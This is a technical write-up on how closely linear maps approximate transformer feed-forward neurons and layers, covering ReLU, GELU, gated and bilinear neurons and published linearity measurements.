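If a ReLU neuron is active on 10% of tokens and its pre-activation is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\mu/\sigma=-1.28$, because the top tenth of a normal distribution starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The best linear fit to the activation has slope 0.1 and explains a variance of $0.010\sigma^2$. The activation's total variance is $0.037\sigma^2$, so R² is 0.27 and the fit leaves almost three quarters of the variance unexplained.

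Multiplying input weights by output weights does far worse, because it gives the neuron a slope of 1. Even with the best constant added, the error has a variance of $0.84\sigma^2$, about 23 times the variance of the activation, so guessing the neuron's average activation on every token would be much more accurate.

The table below repeats the R² calculation for the activity levels that researchers have measured. Every row assumes a plain ReLU neuron with the model's average activity. The last column replaces the Gaussian with a long-tailed exponential distribution. (Falcon and Llama originally had smooth activation functions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced these with ReLU, as described below.)

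| Model | Source | Share of activations above zero | R² if Gaussian | R² if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 3% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Falcon 7B with ReLU | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 6% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Zhu and colleagues | 7% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1.5B gated ReLU model, no penalty | Cetin and colleagues | 16% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 162M squared-ReLU model | Zhu and colleagues | 18% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
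| Llama 7B with ReLU | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 38% | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Squaring the output lowers these numbers, because a squared ReLU curves upwards even where it is active. With Gaussian inputs, R² is 0.12 at Nemotron-H's activity level and 0.24 at the small model's.

If most neurons in a model are active on at most a tenth of tokens, a straight line fitted over all tokens describes most neurons poorly. The exceptions would be neurons whose pre-activations have long upper tails, as in the table's last column, or fall into separate clusters. We can't infer from this how linear the whole layer is, because the errors of different neurons can cancel.

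Averages also hide differences between neurons. R² rises more and more slowly as activity increases, so a layer with half its neurons active on 1% of tokens and half on 19% has an average R² of 0.23 under the Gaussian assumption, compared with 0.27 if all are active on 10%. There is good evidence that activity is uneven within a text. In OPT 6.7B, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of all neurons stayed off for the first 150 tokens of a prompt. If every neuron had an independent 3% chance of being active on each token, only about 1% would stay off that long. Many neurons are evidently active mainly on certain topics or kinds of text, so in a sample of a few documents they can look either inactive or much more active than they usually are.

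### Where the pre-activations lie

A smooth activation function returns almost no exact zeros, so counting zeros doesn't show where its inputs lie. Mirzadeh and colleagues got around this by replacing the activation functions in Falcon 7B and Llama 7B with ReLU and training the models on another 30 billion tokens. Falcon originally used GELU, and Llama's gated neurons used SiLU, a similar smooth function defined as $z$ times the logistic function of $z$. After the change and further training, the share of activations that were exactly zero rose from 1% to 94% in Falcon and from 0% to 62% in Llama.

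These numbers also approximately apply to the original models, because the distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training. So in the original Falcon, roughly 94% of the values going into GELU were negative. Falcon and Llama differ in many ways besides their activation functions, so the comparison doesn't show that GELU causes lower pre-activations than SiLU.

With inputs like Falcon's, a straight line can fit a GELU neuron even worse than a ReLU neuron. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and is positive 6% of the time. The best line then has an R² of 0.19 for ReLU but only about 0.01 for GELU. The inputs lie on both sides of GELU's minimum, so the downward and upward slopes almost cancel and the best line is nearly flat.

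Llama's pre-activations lie closer to zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated from the pre-activation distribution that a ReLU with its kink moved from 0 to 1 would set 95% of activations to zero. If 38% of the values are above 0 and 5% are above 1, a Gaussian that fits both shares has a mean of about −0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. These figures pool all neurons, so a single neuron's distribution may well be narrower and have a different centre. SiLU, Llama's original activation function, bends more gradually than GELU and curves only gently over this range, so it was probably closer to a line on these inputs than the ReLU that replaced it.

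Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence on individual neurons in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They ran the models on Wikipedia text, recorded each neuron's dot-product score on every token, and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They call the neurons with the largest distances, usually the top 1% in each layer, Wasserstein neurons.

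Larger models in the Pythia family, which use GELU, generally contained neurons whose inputs were further from Gaussian. Long tails don't seem to be the main reason for a large Wasserstein distance. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance with the top 1% by excess kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails. The overlap (neurons on both lists divided by neurons on either) was between 0.08 and 0.28, compared with 0.24 to 0.53 for the most lopsided neurons. The exponential column in the table above is therefore not a good general correction for these neurons, many of which have input distributions with several peaks.

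The location of those peaks seems to depend on the activation function. Kong and colleagues show example neurons from the second feed-forward layer of two models of similar size. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, most of the scores form a roughly Gaussian hump centred below zero, with a slightly bumpy tail on the positive side. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, most scores lie near zero and the separate peaks are mainly on the negative side. This makes sense because ReLU erases all differences between negative values and GELU doesn't. But the researchers picked these few neurons for being unusual, so the contrast doesn't describe a typical neuron in either model.

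### What negative pre-activations do

Researchers who treat GELU as a smoother ReLU usually ignore its negative side. To test whether models use that side, Kong and colleagues replaced the pre-activation $z$ with $\max(z,0)$ in the Wasserstein neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, so that these neurons output zero whenever $z$ was negative. All three models have gated neurons, and the intervention changed only the dot product that goes through SiLU.

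Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and changing 5% doubled it in Qwen. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. Changing about 35% of the most Gaussian neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen did as much damage as changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

The damage was greatest in grammar. One of the tests, Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The "matched" column is for the larger group of nearly Gaussian neurons, chosen to do about the same damage to perplexity.

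| Model | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Matched | 1% random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, accuracy fell by 3.7 points in Llama, 5.4 in Mistral and 1.9 in Qwen. On eight tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge, Llama showed the reverse pattern. Changing the Wasserstein neurons lowered scores by about 4 points on average, and the matched change lowered them by about 11. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative side of these neurons matters especially for grammar. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen, where the two interventions lowered scores on the eight other tests by nearly the same amount, about 2.0 and 1.7 points.

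A neuron's negative scores can differ greatly between similar inputs, as one neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows. Kong and colleagues searched 1,000 random pairs of tokens for those with similar input vectors but very different scores. Most of the top ten pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both scores were negative, but one was much lower than the other.

This counts against describing the negative side as either flat at zero, like a ReLU, or a rising line. Suppose two tokens have pre-activations of −0.75 and −3. A ReLU would return 0 for both, and a rising line would give the second token the lower activation. GELU returns −0.17 for the first and −0.004 for the second, so the token with the lower pre-activation gets the higher activation.

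However, the intervention tests only the second of these mistakes. Kong and colleagues never replaced the negative side with a straight line, so the argument against the line is based on the shape of GELU and where the pairs fall on it. They also set the negative side to zero instead of its average, so part of the damage may come from a shift in the neurons' average output, which a constant could correct.

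Another of their experiments supports the linear description of the *positive* side. When they replaced SiLU with the identity function for positive inputs to the Wasserstein neurons and left the negative side alone, performance hardly changed. In contrast, reversing the sign of the negative outputs for 2% of neurons in Llama raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, which they take as evidence that the sign itself carries information. They may well be right, but reversing a number's sign changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero, so reversal is the stronger intervention.

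In LLaMA-2, *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found that a few neurons have large outputs and most have small ones. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept only the largest activations for each token in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and measured how many of the rest they could set to zero before accuracy fell by more than 1%. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, but this doesn't necessarily show that small activations don't matter. The procedure selects activations by size, separately for each token, so it can keep a moderately negative activation on exactly the tokens where it matters. Kong and colleagues' intervention instead removed a neuron's negative values on every token.

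### Why a neuron would learn a threshold

A likely reason for the low activity is superposition, which means that models represent many more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is some property of the text, such as being part of the phrase "social security". The directions for different features can't all be perpendicular, so a neuron that detects one feature also has small contributions to its score from many others. These contributions are called interference.

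Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries and each feature is a random direction of length 1. Two such directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. If 100 other features are present on every token, they add noise to a neuron's score with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Suppose the neuron's own feature adds 1 to the score but occurs on only 1% of tokens. The feature then contributes about 0.010 to the score's variance, and the noise contributes about 0.024. A linear neuron would therefore write mostly noise to the residual stream. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 activates on only about one in 1,500 tokens without its feature, and on almost every token with it.

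Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give an exact construction for the simplest case. Take $n$ features of which exactly one is present at a time, and place them at equal distances around a circle in a two-dimensional stream:

$$w_i=\alpha\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

Neuron $i$ uses $w_i$ as its input weights. When feature $j$ is present, the stream is $w_j$ and the neuron's score is $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi(i-j)/n)$. The strongest interference comes from the two neighbours on the circle, so the bias has to cancel their contribution:

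$$b=-\alpha^2\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n},\qquad \alpha^2\left(1-\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1$$

The second condition makes the activation exactly 1 when the neuron's own feature is present. With five features, a neuron's score is 1.45 for its own feature, 0.45 for each neighbour and −1.17 for the other two. Adding the bias of −0.45 gives 1, 0 and −1.62, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

No linear map can do this for more than three features, because its outputs can vary in only two dimensions when the stream is two-dimensional, and the correct outputs for $n$ features vary in $n-1$. If all features are equally common, the best linear fit has an R² of $2/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for five features and 0.11 for twenty. The weights and bias must grow in magnitude as more features are added to the circle. For twenty features, the input weights have length 4.5 and the bias is −19.4.

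The construction works because only one feature is present at a time. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this from the case where two overlapping features are present together. A threshold easily separates a strong score from a weak one, but a very strong score could come from two features or from one feature at double strength, and a threshold can't separate those cases. If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, they coincide with probability $p^2$, so rare features seldom cause this problem. Features that vary in degree are harder to handle, because a low value of the right feature looks the same as interference from a high value of another. A threshold is therefore less useful to a neuron that has to pass on such a quantity accurately.

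If the argument is right, neurons that handle many overlapping features should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues checked this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector and found the predicted pattern mainly in the first quarter or so of the layers.

They also found neurons in early layers that fit the argument. In Pythia-1B, for example, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Phrases suit the construction well because a token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time.

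Gurnee and colleagues call the evidence from the weights suggestive, which seems right. Their circle has one neuron per feature, whereas early layers apparently represent many more features than they have neurons, and something other than interference could have produced the same weights and biases. A neuron can also have a threshold without a negative bias. Llama's feed-forward layers have no biases, but if the normalised stream has a nonzero average over tokens, the dot product of a neuron's input weights with that average shifts its scores as a bias would.

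In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond to a single broad property, such as text being in French. Interference is probably a smaller problem there, but they suggest that a threshold can still help by turning many small pieces of evidence into a yes-or-no answer.

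## Are gated neurons less linear?

Gated neurons are generally less linear than the neurons discussed so far, because they multiply two dot products. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a neuron with a ReLU gate has an R² of about 0.32, compared with 0.73 for a plain ReLU neuron. A gated neuron is close to linear only if its gate has almost the same value on every token.

### What the gate does

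A gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. Besides its input weights $w$ and output weights $v$, it has gate weights $w_g$, and it computes

$$s=w\cdot\hat{x},\qquad g=w_g\cdot\hat{x},\qquad a=f(g)\,s,\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+a\,v$$

The nonlinear function $f$ acts only on the gate score $g$. In the most common version, SwiGLU, $f$ is SiLU (also called Swish), and in GeGLU it is GELU. The formulas leave out biases, which many of these models don't have.

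*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) studied 12 such models. The Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi models among them use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use GeGLU. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SwiGLU, describes SwiGLU as the prevalent choice in recent language models.

For any fixed gate score, the activation is exactly proportional to the dot-product score $s$. But the gate sets the slope, and the slope can be positive, negative or close to zero:

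| Gate score $g$ | SiLU($g$) | Activation if $s=2$ | Activation if $s=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 5.72 | −5.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | −1.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| −6 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

Knowing $s$ isn't enough to tell whether a gated neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream or subtracts them, whereas a plain ReLU neuron never subtracts them.

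Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, and describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that can make the same token more or less likely. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each neuron's two scores were positive or negative. This neuron's output weights promote "again" as the next token when its activation is positive. On 67.7% of tokens, its gate score was positive and its dot-product score was negative, so it made "again" less likely. On another 17.3%, both scores were negative. SiLU then returns a small negative number, so the product is positive and the neuron makes "again" more likely. Many of the strongest activations in this second case came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". A linear description in terms of the dot-product score $s$ would give the neuron's effect the same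 sign in both cases.

### The best linear fit

Belrose and Rigg show that their method for Gaussian inputs also works for gated layers. Suppose $g$ and $s$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. By Stein's lemma, the best linear fit multiplies $s$ by $\mathbb{E}[f(g)]$ and $g$ by $\mathbb{E}[s\,f'(g)]$, which are the activation's average slopes in $s$ and $g$. The best-fitting matrix for a gated layer therefore generally uses both the gate weights and the input weights.

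The rest of this calculation is our own. For a ReLU gate, the two slopes are $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ and $\rho/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the fit is

$$a\approx\frac{s+\rho g}{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\text{constant}$$

and it explains a variance of $(1+3\rho^2)/2\pi$. To get the total variance, note that $g^2s^2$ has an average of $1+2\rho^2$ and doesn't change if both scores change sign. The tokens with a positive gate score contribute half of that average, so the average squared activation is $\tfrac12(1+2\rho^2)$. The average activation is $\rho/2$. Subtracting its square leaves a variance of $\tfrac12+\tfrac34\rho^2$, and therefore

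$$R^2=\frac{2\,(1+3\rho^2)}{\pi\,(2+3\rho^2)}$$

The best linear fit explains $1/\pi\approx0.32$ of the neuron's variance if the two scores are independent, and $8/(5\pi)\approx0.51$ if they are identical. In the identical case, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)^2$, which has covariance $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ with $s$ and variance $1.5-0.25=1.25$. Dividing the squared covariance by the variance gives $0.64/1.25\approx0.51$.

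Other gate functions give very different results. The table assumes that both scores have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Gate function | R² if the scores are independent | R² if the scores are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic function | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SiLU | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Identity (no nonlinear function) | 0 | 0 |

A gated neuron is less linear when its gate function is closer to a straight line. When the neuron's two scores are independent, the slope of the best-fitting line is the gate's average value. SiLU is close to $g/2$ for small gate scores, so its positive and negative values mostly cancel and the average is 0.21. If the gate scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, R² falls to 0.05. With a standard deviation of 2, R² rises to 0.21, and for very wide distributions it approaches the ReLU gate's 0.32.

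The logistic function always lies between 0 and 1, so its average of 0.5 is large compared with its variation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) tested the logistic function as a gate to limit extreme values in the residual stream. These values were much smaller than with SwiGLU, and the logistic gate performed slightly better once the model had another way of rescaling its outputs. This suggests that a model can have more linear neurons without predicting text any worse, although the experiment didn't measure linearity.

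For large positive gate scores, SiLU($g$) is almost equal to $g$, so the activation is nearly the product $gs$. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested whether models depend on this region. Suppressing large gate values in trained SwiGLU models with 9 and 30 million parameters made performance worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that peaks, rather than growing without limit, learned about equally well. It seems that trained SwiGLU models use this near-product region, but that models can also learn without it.

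### Bilinear neurons

A gated neuron is called bilinear if its gate has no nonlinear function, so that it computes $a=gs$. Reversing the sign of the normalised stream reverses the signs of both scores, $g$ and $s$, and leaves their product unchanged. A linear function would change sign, so the best linear fit to a bilinear neuron is flat for Gaussian inputs with mean zero.

Even so, a bilinear neuron is easier to analyse from its weights than a ReLU neuron, because the product of two scores is a difference of two squares:

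$$gs=\tfrac14(g+s)^2-\tfrac14(g-s)^2$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for whole layers. Choose a direction $u$ in the residual stream, such as one that promotes a particular token. The layer's output along $u$ is then

$$\sum_i (u\cdot v_i)(w_{g,i}\cdot\hat{x})(w_i\cdot\hat{x})=\hat{x}^{\top}Q\,\hat{x}=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot\hat{x})^2$$

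where $i$ runs over the neurons and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Each term depends on one direction in the stream, and the eigenvalues show which directions matter most. The formula is exact for every input and comes entirely from the weights.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of its feed-forward layers. One output feature promoted positive words such as "good" after a negation. The weights showed that it needed both an input feature for a negation such as "not" and one that promoted negative words, so no linear function of the two could describe the rule. An approximation using the two most important eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on tokens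 where the feature was active.

They picked this example because it was clear, but they also tested many other features, including some in two larger models trained on web text. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. Both results include only tokens where the feature was active. The correlations also depend on the autoencoder. In one layer, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

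The bilinear model performed only slightly worse than the others. After the same number of passes through the children's stories, its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 1.337, compared with 1.332 for ReLU gates and 1.321 for SwiGLU. Its perplexity was therefore 1.6% higher than SwiGLU's. The bilinear model trained faster, so with equal training time the losses were almost identical, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336 respectively.

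Pearce and colleagues also replaced SiLU with a linear function in an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B. The general Swish function is $g$ times the logistic function of $\beta g$, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 gradually turns SiLU into the straight line $g/2$. They did this over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher, or about 5% higher perplexity, than that of a copy that kept SiLU and had the same extra training. In an earlier experiment, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, got the same final loss whether they switched to $\beta=0$ immediately or lowered it gradually.

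So TinyLlama can do without most of what the bend in its gate function contributes, at least after retraining. The converted neurons still multiply two scores, so this doesn't show that the neurons were nearly linear. Retraining also changed the weights, so we can learn little from the result about how the original neurons worked.

### Gate and input weights in trained models

Whether 0.32 or 0.51 is the better estimate for a ReLU gate depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. The nearest available evidence is the cosine similarity between gate and input weights, which Gerstner and Schütze computed for every neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It was mostly close to zero, though almost every layer had many outliers. If the stream varied equally in all directions, most neurons would therefore have nearly uncorrelated scores.

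But the stream doesn't vary equally in all directions, and two perpendicular weight vectors can still respond to the same thing. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. Gerstner and Schütze call this overlap in what the weights respond to double checking. They found a neuron in OLMo-7B whose gate and input weights both detect that "well" is a likely next word. In their sample, it activated most strongly on "Oh", just before "well".

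Using two different weight vectors makes a ReLU-gated neuron more selective, because its activation is positive only when both scores are positive. This happens for half of all directions if the vectors are identical, but only a quarter if they are perpendicular. Suppose the stream is a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and four times as much variance along $(1,1)$ as along $(1,-1)$. The scores from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then have a correlation of 0.6, and the best linear approximation to the neuron's activation has an R² of 0.43.

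The gate score and the dot-product score can also have opposite signs on most tokens even when the gate and input weights are similar. For the "again" neuron, the cosine similarity of these weights is about 0.72. If the stream were equally likely to point in any direction, the gate score would be positive and the dot-product score negative on about 12% of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze found this combination on 67.7%. The cosine similarity doesn't reflect the stream's average or its uneven variation, and at least one of these must have a large effect here.

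The similarity between gate and input weights may also change during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that its average absolute value in each layer rose steadily, and that it was higher in a Qwen model than in a model with a different kind of attention. The paper attributes the rise to long training with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. This is compatible with Gerstner and Schütze's result, since an average can rise and still be low. Even perfect alignment would only bring R² to 0.51 for a ReLU gate with zero-mean Gaussian scores.

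### When the gate hardly varies

The simplest way for a gated neuron to be nearly linear is to have a gate that hardly changes. Write $G=f(g)$ for the gate's value. If $s$ has mean zero and is independent of the gate, the best line has slope $\mathbb{E}[G]$, and

$$R^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[G]^2}{\mathbb{E}[G^2]}=\frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $G$ divided by its mean. This holds for any gate function and doesn't require Gaussian scores. If the gate's value typically varies by 10% of its mean, R² is 0.99. At 50% it is 0.80, and at 100% it is 0.50.

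A gated neuron isn't necessarily close to linear, even when its gate is open on nearly every token. The next table, also our own calculation, compares plain ReLU neurons with neurons that have a ReLU gate. We assume that the pre-activation or gate score is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and, for the gated neurons, that $s$ has mean zero and is independent of the gate score.

| Mean pre-activation or gate score | Share of tokens where it is positive | R² for a plain ReLU neuron | R² with a ReLU gate |
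|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The second row matches the activity level that Cetin and colleagues measured in their gated model before adding a penalty. Treating that model's neurons as plain ReLU neurons gave an R² of 0.37 earlier, but including the gate lowers R² to 0.09.

The estimate for Llama 7B is even lower. Mirzadeh and colleagues' measurements suggested gate scores with a mean of about −0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. For a SiLU gate with that distribution, the positive and negative values almost cancel, and R² is about 0.01. But these figures pool all neurons, and a neuron whose gate varies less could be much more linear. The estimate also assumes that $s$ averages zero. If it doesn't, the activation partly follows the gate score, and a fit that uses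 both scores can do better.

Gerstner and Schütze have published data on individual gates in OLMo-7B, including how often each gate score is positive and the average values for each combination of signs. The data don't include variances, so they don't give R² directly. In these data, neurons whose output weights resemble their input weights tend to have positive gate scores less often. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a fifth of all neurons have similar input and output weights but a dissimilar gate vector, and they are especially common in the early-middle layers. If the OLMo pattern holds there too, many of these neurons have gates that are usually closed, so they would be unlikely to be approximately linear over all tokens.

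With SiLU, a gate can also be steady while its score is negative, because the function is flat around its minimum of −0.28, near $g=-1.28$. If a neuron's gate scores are Gaussian with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, and $s$ is independent with mean zero, R² is above 0.99, so the neuron is almost perfectly linear. The best linear fit has a slope of −0.27 in $s$, so multiplying the input weights by the output weights would predict the wrong sign for the neuron's effect.

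## How well does a linear map fit a whole feed-forward layer?

In the small models that researchers have measured directly, the best linear fit explains from 22% to more than 99% of a feed-forward layer's output variance, and two layers of the same model can be at opposite ends of that range. The better-known claim that transformer layers are 99% linear comes from a different measurement, which includes the residual stream as well as what the layers add to it. For models with billions of parameters, there is little evidence, and most of it is indirect.

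### Where the figure of 0.99 comes from

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a linear map turns the residual stream before a transformer block into the stream after it. A block is an attention layer together with a feed-forward layer. They collected the stream vectors of many tokens before and after the block, subtracted the averages, and scaled each collection so that its squared entries added up to 1. With the two collections as the rows of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, their linearity score is

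$$1-\min_A\lVert\tilde XA-\tilde Y\rVert^2$$

The score is the R² of the best linear fit, calculated on the same tokens used for fitting. It was close to 1 for the layers of every text-generating model tested, including models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. Subtracting the stream before a block from the stream after it leaves only what the block added, and the score for that was considerably lower. The paper attributes part of the high score to the small size of these updates.

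A single stream entry and four tokens are enough to show the effect:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry before the block | −20 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Update | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Entry after the block | −19 | −11 | 9 | 21 |

The update depends only on the entry's distance from zero, and no straight line predicts it better than its average does, so the best linear fit to the update has an R² of 0. But copying the old entry predicts the new one with an R² of 0.996, and replacing the update with four coin flips would barely change that figure.

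More generally, let $u$ be the update and $y=x+u$ the new stream. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$ is $x$ itself plus the best linear prediction of $u$, so both fits miss the same variance:

$$1-R^2_y=(1-R^2_u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

If the update has 1% of the new stream's variance, the score is at least 0.99 whatever the block computes.

Updates in real models are often larger than that. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the stream in GPT-2 XL gets about 4.5% longer with each layer. If the updates were perpendicular to the existing stream, their squared length would be about 8% of the new stream's, and the formula would guarantee a score of only about 0.92.

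The rest of the gap may come from a few directions where the stream varies enormously. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that after one of the early blocks of GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions contained 90% of the stream's variance. A linear map that copies those two scores 0.9 but can still be useless. When Salfati kept only the 64 directions in the middle of the network that held about 99% of the variance there, perplexity rose from 47 to 524.

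Razzhigaev and colleagues report that linearity falls during pretraining and rises during fine-tuning, but they scored the two trends differently. The pretraining scores include the old stream, so by the formula they fall whenever the updates grow, even if the updates are no less linear than before. The fine-tuning scores leave out the old stream and so don't have this problem. They rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 (GPT-2 on one task) and 0.38 (OPT-1.3B on another).

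They also trained small models with a penalty that pushed successive streams to point in similar directions. The updates became less linear, although one would expect the opposite. Similar streams and linear updates are evidently separate properties. Performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, improved slightly.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied this score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that process images as well as text, and reports almost perfect linearity. The text sample had only 1,563 tokens, while the residual stream has 4,096 entries. With fewer tokens than entries, a linear map can generally reproduce any set of outputs exactly, so the text result doesn't show whether the layers are linear. The image sample is better, with 21,964 tokens, though a fit to pure noise would still score about 0.19.

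They also report high linearity for the updates alone, but by their paper's definitions, this second score must equal the first for every layer. The second score fits $\tilde XA$ to $\tilde Y-\tilde X$ without rescaling the difference, so adding the identity matrix to $A$ gives the first fit with the same error. A high value therefore doesn't show that the updates are linear.

### Fitting the feed-forward layer alone

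An earlier regression left out the residual stream and used a larger sample. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) wanted to write the output of BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, as a sum of contributions. The feed-forward layers were the obstacle, because everything else could be written as sums of vectors once the attention weights and normalisation factors were known. GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs, so training might have moved the neurons' inputs into that range and made the layers almost linear.

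Mickus and colleagues ran 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, about 900,000 tokens, through BERT and fitted a linear map from each feed-forward layer's standardised inputs to its standardised outputs. The maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained (R² of 0.4 to 0.7). They were fitted and evaluated on the same tokens, but with more than a thousand tokens per input dimension, this can hardly have raised R². The researchers concluded that BERT actively uses the nonlinear function.

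Whipp extended this to every feed-forward layer of three text-generating models, each with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 entries. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, while llama-160m, a small model built like Llama, has gated neurons with SiLU. The table shows R² on the 20% of Wikipedia tokens that Whipp held out from the fit. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
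|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The average R² across layers is 0.57 for GPT-2, 0.79 for Pythia and 0.59 for llama, but it varies between layers. GPT-2's second and third layers are its most linear, and its middle layers are strongly nonlinear. In Pythia, the second layer is the least linear, and R² climbs steadily from the seventh layer onwards.

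The profiles of the two GELU models are closer to unrelated than to opposite, although Whipp describes them as opposite. The correlation between their columns is only −0.2, while the correlation between Pythia's column and llama's is 0.7 (both are our own calculations, from only twelve layers each). So the activation function doesn't determine which layers are close to linear.

Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than determined by the architecture. This is plausible, but comparing GPT-2 with Pythia doesn't quite establish it. The two models have the same width, depth and activation function, but GPT-2's feed-forward layers receive the residual stream after the attention layer in the same block has added to it, whereas Pythia's receive it before. The models also encode token positions differently and were trained on different data. Training one architecture twice from different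 random starting weights would be a cleaner test.

The choice of text matters less. Whipp repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the profiles correlated with those for Wikipedia at 0.95 or higher in every case. On average, a layer's R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07, and the largest change was about 0.20. All three texts are English prose, so we can't draw conclusions about computer code or other languages from these results.

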